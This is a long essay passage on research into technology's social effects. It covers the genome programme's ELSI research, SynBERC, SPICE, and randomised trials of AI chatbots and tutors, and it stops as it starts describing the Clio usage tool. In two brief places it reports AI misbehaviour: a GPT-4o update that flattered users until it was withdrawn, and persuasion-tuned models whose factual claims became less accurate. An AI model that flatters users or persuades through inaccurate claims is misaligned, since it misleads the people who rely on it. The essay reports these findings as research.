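The technology scholar David Collingridge described the basic difficulty in 1980. While a technology is young and easy to change, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, and once the effects are plain, changing it is slow and expensive. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* gives one of his examples, from energy planning. Planners expect demand for electricity to grow, so they build extra power stations to be safe. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more, which seems to confirm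 the forecast. More power stations of the same kind then look like a safer investment than a different kind of energy system.

Collingridge wanted decision-makers to keep several options open and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they could find quickly and fix cheaply, rather than rely on better forecasting. He was wary of technologies with long lead times, very large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power or the American space shuttle. Genus and Stirling find that later writers cite the dilemma often but engage much less with his remedies. They also point out that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could get any influence over more powerful interests.

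Pairing social researchers with scientists mostly addresses the first half of the dilemma, because the social researchers look for likely effects while the work is under way. But early warning is useful only if someone can then change the work.

### The Human Genome Project

In October 1988 James Watson, the new head of the Human Genome Project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced at a press conference that part of the project's budget would pay for research on its effects on society. The project was going to map and sequence all human genetic information, and many people feared that insurers and employers would use the results against anyone with a genetic disorder. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) traces what became of the resulting research programme, usually known by its initials, ELSI.

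The Human Genome Project's programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) initially received 3 per cent of the NIH genome budget. Its share reached 5 per cent in 1991, and Congress made that the legal minimum in 1993. By the end of the 1999 fiscal year, NIH had spent more than $58 million on the programme, and the Department of Energy, the project's other American sponsor, had spent $18.2 million. The programme awarded research grants to academics. It also had a working group of experts in law, ethics, genetics and medicine, who were supposed to develop policy options.

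Cystic fibrosis screening was an early test case. Researchers had found the gene, and doctors could soon offer healthy people a test to see whether they might pass on the disease. Nobody knew how people would react to the results, or whether insurers would penalise them for a bad one. According to Hanna (1995), in *Society's Choices*, the working group held a workshop in September 1990 and pressed for pilot studies. NIH invited applications the following April, and eight institutions shared $1 million and started work in 1992. That August, Congress's technology advisers reported that screening was quickly becoming routine. By early 1993 the test was much cheaper, it detected at least 90 per cent of carriers, and much of the debate had died down. The pilot studies could still improve counselling, but they were too late to affect whether screening went ahead.

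Hanna considered this a symptom of a design flaw. The programme had no authority over policy and no clear way to get its findings to people who had that authority. Its grants produced many journal articles, but few policymakers would read them. She did credit the pilot studies with setting a useful precedent by measuring psychological and social effects in a kind of clinical study that normally looked only at safety and accuracy. The National Cancer Institute later took a similar approach to a genetic marker for cancer.

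The working group also overlooked commercial questions inside the project, assuming that other NIH staff were handling them. By Hanna's count, the programme made only one grant on links between universities and industry, for $100,000. Watson and the director of NIH then clashed over patenting genetic sequences, and the dispute contributed to Watson's resignation.

In 1996, Watson's successor, Francis Collins, vetoed the group's plan for a book on behavioural genetics. The group's chair, Lori Andrews, resigned in protest at what she saw as interference in its budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy needed limits because it was not a free-standing commission. He and his counterpart at the Department of Energy ordered an outside review, which recommended splitting up the group's functions. The remaining members resigned,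 and by 1997 the group no longer existed. Dolan and colleagues leave open whether Collins wanted to get rid of it. They note that several government committees took over parts of its policy role, though few were truly independent of NIH.

The arrangement left Watson and his successors in charge, and accounts differ on whether he ever wanted the programme to have influence. Andrews, who had by then quarrelled with the programme, reported him as saying that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes him as saying that the programme "kept us from being attacked". But people who had worked closely with him told Hanna that he sincerely thought the issues too important to leave to scientists.

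The programme still has respectable results. Dolan and colleagues credit its research with contributing to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, better consent forms, NIH rules on sharing genomic data and the evidence behind a Supreme Court decision against gene patents. It is hard to say how much the programme added, because a law has many causes and the programme funds one of the institutions behind their review. But they also reasonably point out that before 1990, people thinking about the social effects of a new technology had almost no research to draw on.

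Most of these results concern how other people use genetic information. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* (2025) recounts the philosopher Philip Kitcher's complaint that the programme did too little to steer the genetic research itself. This criticism seems to me too harsh when applied to the sequencing, because a prejudiced insurer could have made just as much use of a genome sequenced differently.

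### SynBERC

Synthetic biologists try to design living things as engineers design machines, ideally from standard genetic parts. In 2006 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding a coalition of their laboratories, the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC), and required it to study the ethical, security and social aspects of its work. The social researchers worked inside the centre, where the anthropologist Paul Rabinow led "Human Practices", one of its four main lines of research.

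Rabinow and his colleagues wanted to avoid the genome programme's habit of studying "implications" from a distance, so they promised to develop "collaborative ethical practices" with the biologists. Bennett, one of Rabinow's collaborators, reports in his doctoral thesis, *Bio-fabrication* (2011), that elite biologists had little incentive to change how they worked and that the social scientists had no power to make them. When Bennett moved to a related facility that made standard genetic parts, one of its directors publicly described Bennett's job as keeping the engineers from "slipping into nerd rapture". The other said privately that he wanted Bennett around because his presence was useful.

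The arrangement ended in a public quarrel. The fullest account is *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011), a New York Times article by Jennifer Gollan that the campaign group GMWatch reposted. By then the NSF had granted SynBERC about $23.3 million, and Rabinow had received about $723,000 over five years. In March 2010 the NSF reported that parts of the security research seemed "primarily observational" and called for new leadership. Six months later the bioengineer Drew Endy replaced Rabinow, who stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011. Three of his doctoral students also left their posts.

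Rabinow said he had proposed practical ways to improve security and that the scientists had largely ignored them. SynBERC's director, Jay Keasling, said that Rabinow had neither explained what he wanted to do nor done it. The centre's administrative director, Kevin Costa, said that Rabinow never produced a handbook the scientists could understand. Costa also said that companies in the project had asked Rabinow for advice on talking to the public after an accident and never got it. Rabinow replied that a communication plan was not his responsibility.

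Bennett's thesis gives each side some support. It confirms the imbalance of power that Rabinow complained about. But it also says that the group deliberately concentrated on the habits and dispositions scientists need to lead an ethical life, rather than on risk and security. Their colleagues found this "trivial, irritating, and beside the point". Biologists who had hoped for a safety manual had some reason to be annoyed by an inquiry into vice and virtue. Bennett accepts that the work disappointed the biologists, the NSF and the group itself, but he calls it a success as an experiment because it revealed why such collaboration is difficult. That is a fair assessment of an experiment, though it would not have reassured a funder who wanted safer laboratories.

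The centre's social research changed after the quarrel. Bernstein's *Building the Future with Biology* describes later policy researchers working directly with biologists on organisms with built-in safety features, such as cells that die outside their intended host or cannot exchange DNA with wild organisms. The book celebrates SynBERC's ten years and was funded by the centre's grant, so it is hardly neutral. But it does describe social researchers contributing to a technical design, which Rabinow's group did not manage to do. The later researchers seem to have done so by choosing problems that the biologists already recognised.

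### Midstream modulation

Erik Fisher, another researcher who worked inside laboratories, tried to influence much smaller decisions. Fisher, Roop Mahajan and Carl Mitcham set out the idea in *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (2006). A government decides what research to fund "upstream", and regulators and customers deal with the product "downstream". In between, scientists make many choices about materials, equipment and methods, usually without thinking of them as social choices. An outsider who asks about these choices as they come up might alter, or "modulate", some of them.

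Fisher tried for almost three years to bring social research into an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado that worked on nanotechnology. He met researchers regularly to discuss a decision they were facing, including the opportunity or problem, the considerations that mattered, the alternatives, and what might come of each. He distinguished three stages. First, social considerations already affect laboratory work, whether or not anybody notices. Second, with prompting, researchers become aware of this. Third, they may deliberately change what they do.

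A later NSF-funded project, Socio-Technical Integration Research, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. It sent about ten doctoral students into some twenty laboratories in several countries, typically for twelve weeks each. The studies recorded modest changes to technical work, including experimental set-ups, safety practices and waste handling, though the students had no authority to order any of them. Because the students followed decisions week by week, they could also describe how a question had led to a change, which is difficult to do for a law passed eighteen years after a programme began.

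The main criticism is that the method suits small decisions better than large ones. A guest researcher in a laboratory can ask whether a less toxic material would work, but would probably lose access by asking whether the laboratory should exist. Laboratories also had to agree to take part, so the ones most hostile to such questions probably stayed out. The people who recorded changes were often also hoping to cause them.

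### SPICE and responsible innovation

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a British project, costing about £1.6 million, to study whether reflective particles released high in the atmosphere could cool the planet. Its engineers planned to float a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump water up to it through a hose. The water would have had no effect on the climate, but the trial was controversial because it was a step towards a technology that could affect the weather of people who had never agreed to it.

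The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, would not let the trial go ahead until it had passed a "stage gate", a review of the kind that companies use in product development. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described the case in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013). Owen had helped to design the gate, and Macnaghten, a social scientist, chaired the panel. Their framework has four dimensions, all of which are easier to understand through the trial:

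- Anticipation means exploring what a technology might lead to, without claiming to predict it. The SPICE team had to describe possible future uses and effects, and say how it would review them as new information came in.
- Reflexivity means that researchers and funders examine their own purposes and assumptions. The engineers could see the trial as a test of a hose, but they had to consider why others saw it as the start of something larger.
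- Inclusion means bringing in people from outside the project. The team had to find ways of learning what the public and interested groups thought.
- Responsiveness is the "capacity to change shape or direction" when values or circumstances change. The funder could hold back the trial if the answers were not good enough.

The panel met in June 2011 and applied five criteria. It was satisfied that the trial was safe and complied with regulations, but wanted more work on communication, future effects and public views. The funder postponed the trial that September, while campaigners were demanding that the government cancel it. Nick Pidgeon and colleagues, who ran public workshops on SPICE, found that almost all participants were willing to consider the trial as research, though very few were fully comfortable with putting particles in the stratosphere.

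In May 2012 the project's leader announced that the team had called off the trial. His reasons were that rules for this kind of experiment were lacking and that people connected with the project had applied to patent a similar delivery system. The modelling and laboratory work continued.

The review gate delayed the SPICE trial, which gave the other problems time to emerge. But the panel never rejected the trial, so SPICE doesn't prove that a review gate can stop a project. None of the panel's five criteria concerned patents, which the genome programme had also neglected. Someone who thinks geoengineering research is urgent could also object that all this effort went into stopping a harmless spray of water.

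Responsible innovation has since spread well beyond this case. *Adapt or perish?* (2014) describes how European funders, who had run their own versions of the genome programme since 1994, moved towards this approach. Genus and Stirling worry that it often concerns how to carry out research once the larger choice of which research to pursue has been made. They also find that its supporters say little about power. SPICE fits the first complaint fairly well, because the gate came after the decision to fund the project.

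### Did the social researchers have any power?

| Case | Position of the social researchers | Who could change the technical work | Clearest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome programme | Grant-holders and advisers | NIH and Department of Energy managers | Psychological and social measures in clinical studies |
| SynBERC | Staff inside the centre | The biologists and the centre's directors | Organisms with safety features, after Rabinow's replacement |
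| Midstream modulation | Guests in the laboratory | The laboratory's own scientists | Small changes to methods and safety |
| SPICE | Members of a review panel | The funder and the project team | A trial delayed, then cancelled |

Only the SPICE panel had anything like formal power, and even it only advised the funder, who made the decision. The genome programme had by far the most money, guaranteed by law, but its budget gave it no say in anything else. Fisher's students had neither money nor authority and still changed some technical decisions, so a social researcher can have influence without power. This seems to work when the change takes few resources and the scientists don't mind making it.

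If the NSF had let Rabinow veto experiments, the biologists would have had to listen to him, but he still might not have written anything they could use.

*Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* proposes giving 5 per cent of geoengineering research budgets to social and ethical research, as in the genome project, but making that research independent. Independence would protect social researchers from vetoes like the one Lori Andrews faced, but it would also put them further from the laboratory, where Fisher's students got their results. A funder could reasonably want both independent critics outside the laboratory and collaborators inside it.

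These four cases can't establish which arrangement works best. They differ in their science, funding and personalities as well as in how much power the social researchers had, and nobody ran the same project without social researchers for comparison. The cases are also famous partly because people quarrelled over them. A biologist who quietly dropped a bad idea after talking to a social researcher would have left no record. Much of the evidence also comes from people with a stake in the outcome, because Bennett, Fisher and the designers of the SPICE gate were describing their own work.

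### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

All four projects relied on public money, which gave someone outside the laboratory a reason to ask questions and a way to insist on answers. Stanford University has since attached a similar condition to some of its AI research funding. A company that pays for its own models has no such funder, so any conditions its work must meet before proceeding have to come from the company itself or from a government.

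Competition makes this harder. Collingridge thought it narrows the options people consider and dulls their critical judgement. The SPICE team could call off its trial without losing customers to a competitor.

In other ways an AI company is better placed than the genome programme, which had to wait for legislators to restrain insurers. A company that finds a problem with its own product can change it. It may also see effects sooner, because millions of people can be using a model within weeks. However, its research also has to move faster. The cystic fibrosis studies took under two years to get from a workshop to their first work with patients, and an AI study that slow could easily describe a model that its developer has already replaced.

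By Collingridge's standards, the behaviour of a hosted model is flexible, because its developer can adjust it fairly cheaply, but the data centres are not. They have most of the features he warned about, including heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and a company that has paid for them will want to use them. Social researchers may therefore find it much easier to persuade a company to change a safeguard than to reconsider the scale of its business.

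Finally, Andrews and Rabinow could resign and tell people why, and Bennett could put his complaints in a thesis. Social research teams inside AI companies may be bound by confidentiality, so outsiders might never hear of a similar quarrel there.

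## Controlled experiments with people using AI

People who study AI products can often make a fair comparison by randomly choosing who gets the product and who doesn't. Nobody made such a comparison for the Human Genome Project, which was run only once and included social researchers, so it is hard to say how much difference they made.

A study of a maths website in Arizona shows why experiments assign people to groups at random. About 6,000 middle school students had access to Goblins, a practice site with an AI tutor, during the 2025–26 school year. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used the site less. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread out. A gain of this size would move a student from the middle of the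 group past about 4 per cent of the others.) But the students who practised more may have been keener on maths, in which case they would have done better even without the tutor.

A randomised controlled trial deals with this problem by splitting keen and reluctant students roughly evenly between the two groups. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the product or something that came with it.

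To find out whether a capability score predicts results in use, researchers need to know how well the model does alone, how well people do with it, and how well similar people do without it. Without that last comparison, they can't tell whether the model helped, because people who did well with it might have done just as well on their own, and even those who did badly might have done worse without it. In the three-layer framework, studies of how people perform with a model are part of human interaction evaluation.

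### A medical study with all three measurements

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs) help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that might arise at home, such as a 20-year-old student suddenly getting a terrible headache on a night out. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that a person in each scenario might reasonably suspect.

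The researchers recruited 1,298 British adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

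| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | at most about 48% | no significant difference from model users |

The models nearly always identified the problem, but people who consulted them were less likely to name a relevant condition than the control group, which had no model. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, and its first figure is calculated from that ratio. Having a model made no detectable difference to how well people judged whether to stay at home or call an ambulance.

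Bean and colleagues could trace much of the failure because they had the transcripts. When people rather than researchers described the case, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, depending on the model. Some of the failure therefore came from the models' answers, and a good deal more arose because people did not write down relevant conditions that the models had mentioned.

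The first loss came partly from what people told the model. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and the person added further symptoms later in only seven of those. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could cause the symptoms, which left the model little room to suggest anything else. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so a doctor would have asked questions.

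The models made mistakes too. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia" in a message, although they had little to do with the problem. Another recommended the Australian emergency number. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

People then had to choose among the model's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. People put an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7 per cent were correct. They therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's list at random.

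Bean and colleagues tested two ways a developer might find such problems without recruiting 1,298 people. The first used 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models generally passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80 per cent on the questions while people using it succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. In the second test, a language model played the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, much more often than the real participants. They also had difficulty with different scenarios than people did, so a developer couldn't simply adjust the simulated results downward to predict how people would do.

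One reason for caution is that the models scored 94.9 per cent when given tidy descriptions written by doctors, which real patients don't have. However, the participants had the same descriptions and could have passed them on in full. Another reason is that the participants were not ill. A person with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well.

Even when given the whole scenario, the models chose the right course of action in only 56.3 per cent of cases. A developer could have discovered this with a capability evaluation that covered what the patient should do as well as what was wrong.

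The three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but are unsure whether users will benefit. They cite an earlier study in which radiologists reading chest X-rays did no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI did by itself. If specialists can fail to benefit from a good model, giving models more medical knowledge may not be enough to help the public. Bean and colleagues recommend that developers test medical chatbots with a varied group of real users before releasing them.

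### Software developers who thought they were faster

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with experienced programmers in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

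The developers took 19 per cent longer to complete the tasks with AI. Before starting, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

METR randomised tasks rather than people so that it could compare each developer with themselves, which helps when there are only 16 of them. These developers were not typical, because they knew their code extremely well and worked on large projects with high standards, so an assistant had less to offer them than a newcomer. Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the setting that might have contributed to the slowdown.

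A few months earlier, in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) had reported a speedup at Google. They gave 96 of the company's engineers a complex, realistic work task and estimated that AI features cut the time it took by about 21 per cent, with a wide margin of error. They warned that the figure might not apply to other tools or later years, and the same is true of METR's slowdown.

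METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 per cent less, though both estimates were consistent with no effect. METR suspected that the real gains were larger, because many developers had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. Such trials become harder to run as AI tools become more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without them.

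The slowdown therefore applies to past tools and isn't evidence about current ones. The developers' mistake about their own speed matters for longer. They were experts who had just done the work, yet they were wrong about whether AI had helped or hurt. A company that had relied only on their estimates would have recorded a substantial productivity gain.

### Emotional reliance on ChatGPT

Loneliness and dependence on a chatbot are harder to measure than speed. In March 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI published two studies on whether talking to ChatGPT increases them. One was a trial, and the other analyzed how people were already using the product.

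*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned people to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more engaging one, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

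The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less, whichever version they had.

The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the type of conversation, but participants largely decided for themselves how long to spend, so that last result can't show whether heavy use makes people lonely or lonely people use the chatbot more. The same difficulty arose with the Goblins students. Every group also used a chatbot, so the trial can compare designs but can't show how people would have fared without one.

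For the platform analysis, OpenAI ran automated classifiers over more than three million ChatGPT conversations to look for signs of emotional engagement, and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. If only a small group relies on the chatbot emotionally, the average result across the trial's 981 participants could look harmless even if some of them were harmed. But the platform analysis can't establish that ChatGPT caused anybody's distress, for much the same reason as before.

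The two studies are a good example of a developer giving outside researchers access to a product that millions of people use, but it is harder to find a decision that the studies changed. A month later, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company had to withdraw it.

### What makes a model persuasive

People had worried that larger models would be much better at changing political opinions, or that models would tailor their arguments to each person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of model size and personalisation with those of post-training and prompts, which developers and users control, so developers could act directly on the results. Post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a huge collection of text, and a prompt gives the model instructions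 before it starts talking.

Researchers ran three experiments with nearly 77,000 people, covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants gave their opinion on an issue, discussed it with a model, and gave their opinion again. The researchers compared the change in opinion with the change in a control group.

Post-training a model for persuasion increased its effect on people's opinions by as much as 51 per cent, enough to turn an average shift of 8 points on a 100-point scale into one of about 12. Changing the prompt increased the effect by as much as 27 per cent. Making the model larger or personalising its arguments mattered less. The most persuasive models worked largely by filling their messages with factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

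This trial comes closer than any other here to combining capability research with social research, because it varied how the model was built or instructed. A company that tested for persuasion only when it trained a bigger model would miss the effects of post-training. It should also test after post-training, even when the goal was something else, such as making the model more engaging. It should measure accuracy at the same time, since a persuasion score alone would make the less truthful model look better.

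The experiments probably overstate what a chatbot could do in an election campaign. The participants had agreed to discuss politics with it and were paid to do so, whereas a voter can close the window. They also encountered no counterarguments from friends, newspapers or a rival party's chatbot during the conversation.

### Three trials of AI tutors

In 2026 three teams published randomised trials of AI tutors, with results that ranged from a substantial gain to a substantial loss.

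Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial that the company ran with Fab AI in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Half of the mathematics classes in each school and year group were randomly assigned to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in two of their four weekly lessons. The teacher introduced the topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini on a shared device, and the teacher then led a discussion and summed up. Teachers in the control classes received the same training but taught as usual. An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and marked the tests.

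After eight weeks, students in the Gemini classes had gained an average of 0.258 standard deviations more than students in the control classes. That would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google equates it to more than a year of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The margin of error runs from 0.027 to 0.488, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 of the 1,763 enrolled students took the final test.

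*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. The students were behind in mathematics and already attended extra sessions. In randomly chosen year groups, those sessions switched to Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo, which asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Students in the other year groups kept their usual mixture of teaching, worksheets and practice software.

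The Khan Academy groups gained an extra 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Oreopoulos and Low point out that earlier studies found about the same benefit from Khan Academy without an AI tutor. The AI tutor, Khanmigo, may therefore have contributed nothing to the gains.

They could also see how little the students used it. Although 96 per cent of students tried Khanmigo, the typical student sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Just 14.5 per cent of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the rest were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or messages such as "idk". One student told the tutor to give them the answer because they had already got the question wrong.

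In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, emphasizes a larger figure of 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated gain for a student who took part for the whole second year. That figure is reasonable for a school that can keep students in the programme. But like the smaller figure, it measures the effect of the whole package, so it doesn't show whether the AI contributed.

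The third trial took place at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025. According to Barshay, the provost asked for it before offering the university's AI assistant to all 40,000 students, which is the order a sociotechnical approach calls for. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly chose 15 of 30 instructors to add the assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that each instructor selected.

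Final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections where students had access to the assistant than in other sections of the same course. Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower with access, though the statistical support was weaker. Participation in online course activities fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

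| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 | 6,902 results, many students counted in several terms | 2,379 |
| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Use of the AI | Part of the lesson | Practice compulsory, asking the tutor optional | Optional |
| Uptake | 69% reached the planned 12 hours | Median student messaged on a third of practice days | About 15% ever used it |
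| Control group | Ordinary lessons | Extra sessions, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the assistant |
| Measure | Test by an outside firm | Standard national test | Final course grade |
| Effect | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.29 to −0.37 |

The Maryland result is the hardest to believe. In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* (2026), the education professor Brendan Bartanen points out that only about 15 per cent of students with access ever opened the assistant, and about 40 per cent of those used it in only one session. If the whole loss across all courses had come from the students who opened it, their grades would have had to fall by nearly two standard deviations on average, enough to take a mid-ranked student almost to the bottom of the class.

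Access could have done harm indirectly. Perhaps an official assistant made students think that using AI for coursework was acceptable, so they used ChatGPT. Perhaps instructors who had the assistant put less into their course websites. Chance could also explain the result. Each side had 15 instructors, and the outcome was a course grade rather than an independent test, so a few strict markers could shift the average. Bartanen thinks a reader could reasonably dismiss the findings because of the low uptake alone. That seems slightly too strong, since a trial of access is meant to measure indirect effects as well. The result gives the provost a reason to investigate further, but it is a poor estimate of how the assistant affects the people who use it.

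It can also hardly be called a trial of tutoring. The assistant had a mode that guided students towards an answer, but by the end of term only two instructors had it switched on. Liu and colleagues found that nearly three-quarters of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than one in a hundred were for feedback on the student's own work.

### What might explain the different results

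No trial assigned students to different countries, so any explanation of the contrast is conjecture. The clearest difference is how much choice students had about using the AI. In Sierra Leone a teacher had planned the lesson around it, so avoiding it would have taken effort. In Tennessee the practice was compulsory, but students could ignore the tutor and mostly did, while in Maryland they could ignore the whole program.

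Some evidence fits this explanation. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) involved 7,200 students whose instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. Their students did better in supervised exams taken without AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested a more structured version of AI help in Tennessee. It made students more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake, although the evidence from a later test was weaker.

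A different explanation is that AI helps most where the alternative is worst. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in the countryside, while many of the Tennessee control students had adaptive practice software. Oreopoulos and Low note that older educational software also had its largest effects where it replaced especially weak teaching. If so, the same Gemini lessons might do little in Tennessee, even if a teacher ran them well.

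The Sierra Leone trial can't show how much of the gain came from Gemini, because the control classes also lacked the devices, the work in pairs and the new lesson plans. Any of those could have produced part of the gain. Google acknowledges this and describes the trial as a test of a whole approach in which teachers were essential. To isolate the effect of the AI, a trial would need a control group that had the same devices and lesson structure but used ordinary software.

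The model itself probably matters too, and there is better evidence about one aspect of its design. Oreopoulos and Low cite a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high school students practised with GPT-4. Students with an unrestricted version solved more practice problems but did worse in a later exam without it, while those with a version that behaved like a tutor avoided this harm. Practice scores alone would have made both versions look successful. Both versions went to students in the same setting, so differences between countries or schools can't explain the result.

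Off-the-shelf AI doesn't always have this effect. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic in supervised sessions. Those with access to AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards, and they still had the advantage a week later. The supervision may have helped, because students had little to do except learn the topic.

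Average results also hide who benefits. In Sierra Leone, students who were already good at mathematics gained the most, so the tutor widened the gap between strong and weak students. Google wants to narrow that gap, and its researchers write that this "will not come for free from improving AI capabilities". They suspect that motivation and reading ability are among the obstacles. This is an unusually clear case of a developer concluding from a social study that a more capable model would not solve the problem. So far Google has used the conclusion to plan further trials, and there is no sign that it has changed the model.

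In 2026, Khan Academy redesigned its site so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice, because students weren't seeking it out. It based the redesign on its own observations, before Oreopoulos and Low had published. An earlier change, which opened the chat window automatically from January 2026, had made no detectable difference to how often students sent messages, according to the trial's records.

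### What trials of this kind miss

Most of these experiments were short. Eight weeks of lessons can't show whether students will keep studying once the tutor is no longer a novelty, and four weeks with a chatbot can't show what happens to a friendship over several years. The Tennessee trial was the exception, and its team would probably have reported a failure if they had stopped after one year. The estimated gain was close to zero in the first year and larger in the second, when students practised more, although the difference between the years could be chance.

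Another problem with long trials is that the model changes. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, submitted the paper the following May and published it in 2026. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro six weeks into the trial. The researchers allowed this because a real classroom would also get the new version, but the result can't be attributed to either model alone.

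*StudentBench* (2026) offers a partial solution. It randomly assigns students preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutoring, and adds new AI models as they come out. Developers could use an ongoing trial like this much as they use a benchmark. It would suit outcomes that can be measured quickly and clearly, such as practice exam scores, much better than outcomes such as loneliness.

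How people use a model may also change more slowly than the model itself. Students failed to ask educational software for help long before it could hold a conversation, and patients have long left out important symptoms. If such habits persist, developers can still learn what to look for from an old trial, even when its percentages no longer apply.

None of these designs can detect effects that appear only at scale. A trial compares people who have a product with people who don't, while the world around both groups stays much the same. Bean and colleagues, for example, found no significant evidence that chatbots made people think their symptoms were more urgent. They still want health services to watch for this effect, because even a slight tendency could fill emergency departments if millions of people relied on the same model. A trial with 600 answers per group could easily miss a tendency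 that small, and no trial of individual patients would show how a crowded hospital affects everyone else waiting for care.

In schools and jobs, too, the effects of AI may depend on how many people use it. Students in one class with a good AI tutor may get better grades than those in the class next door, but if every class has one, universities may raise their entry requirements and teachers may set different work. Researchers can randomise whole schools or towns to measure some of these wider effects, but they can't randomise an economy, and once a product has spread that widely there may be nobody left for a control group.

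## Usage data from deployed models

A trial of a few thousand people can easily miss a rare problem, but a developer with hundreds of millions of users probably has examples of it in its records. Those records also contain medical worries and business secrets, so staff shouldn't simply read through them, and there are too many to read. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) described how Anthropic handles both difficulties. Claude models read the conversations, and researchers see only descriptions of large groups of them. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights.

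### How Clio works

Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one, a user asks for a caption for a video about why small businesses should use video marketing.

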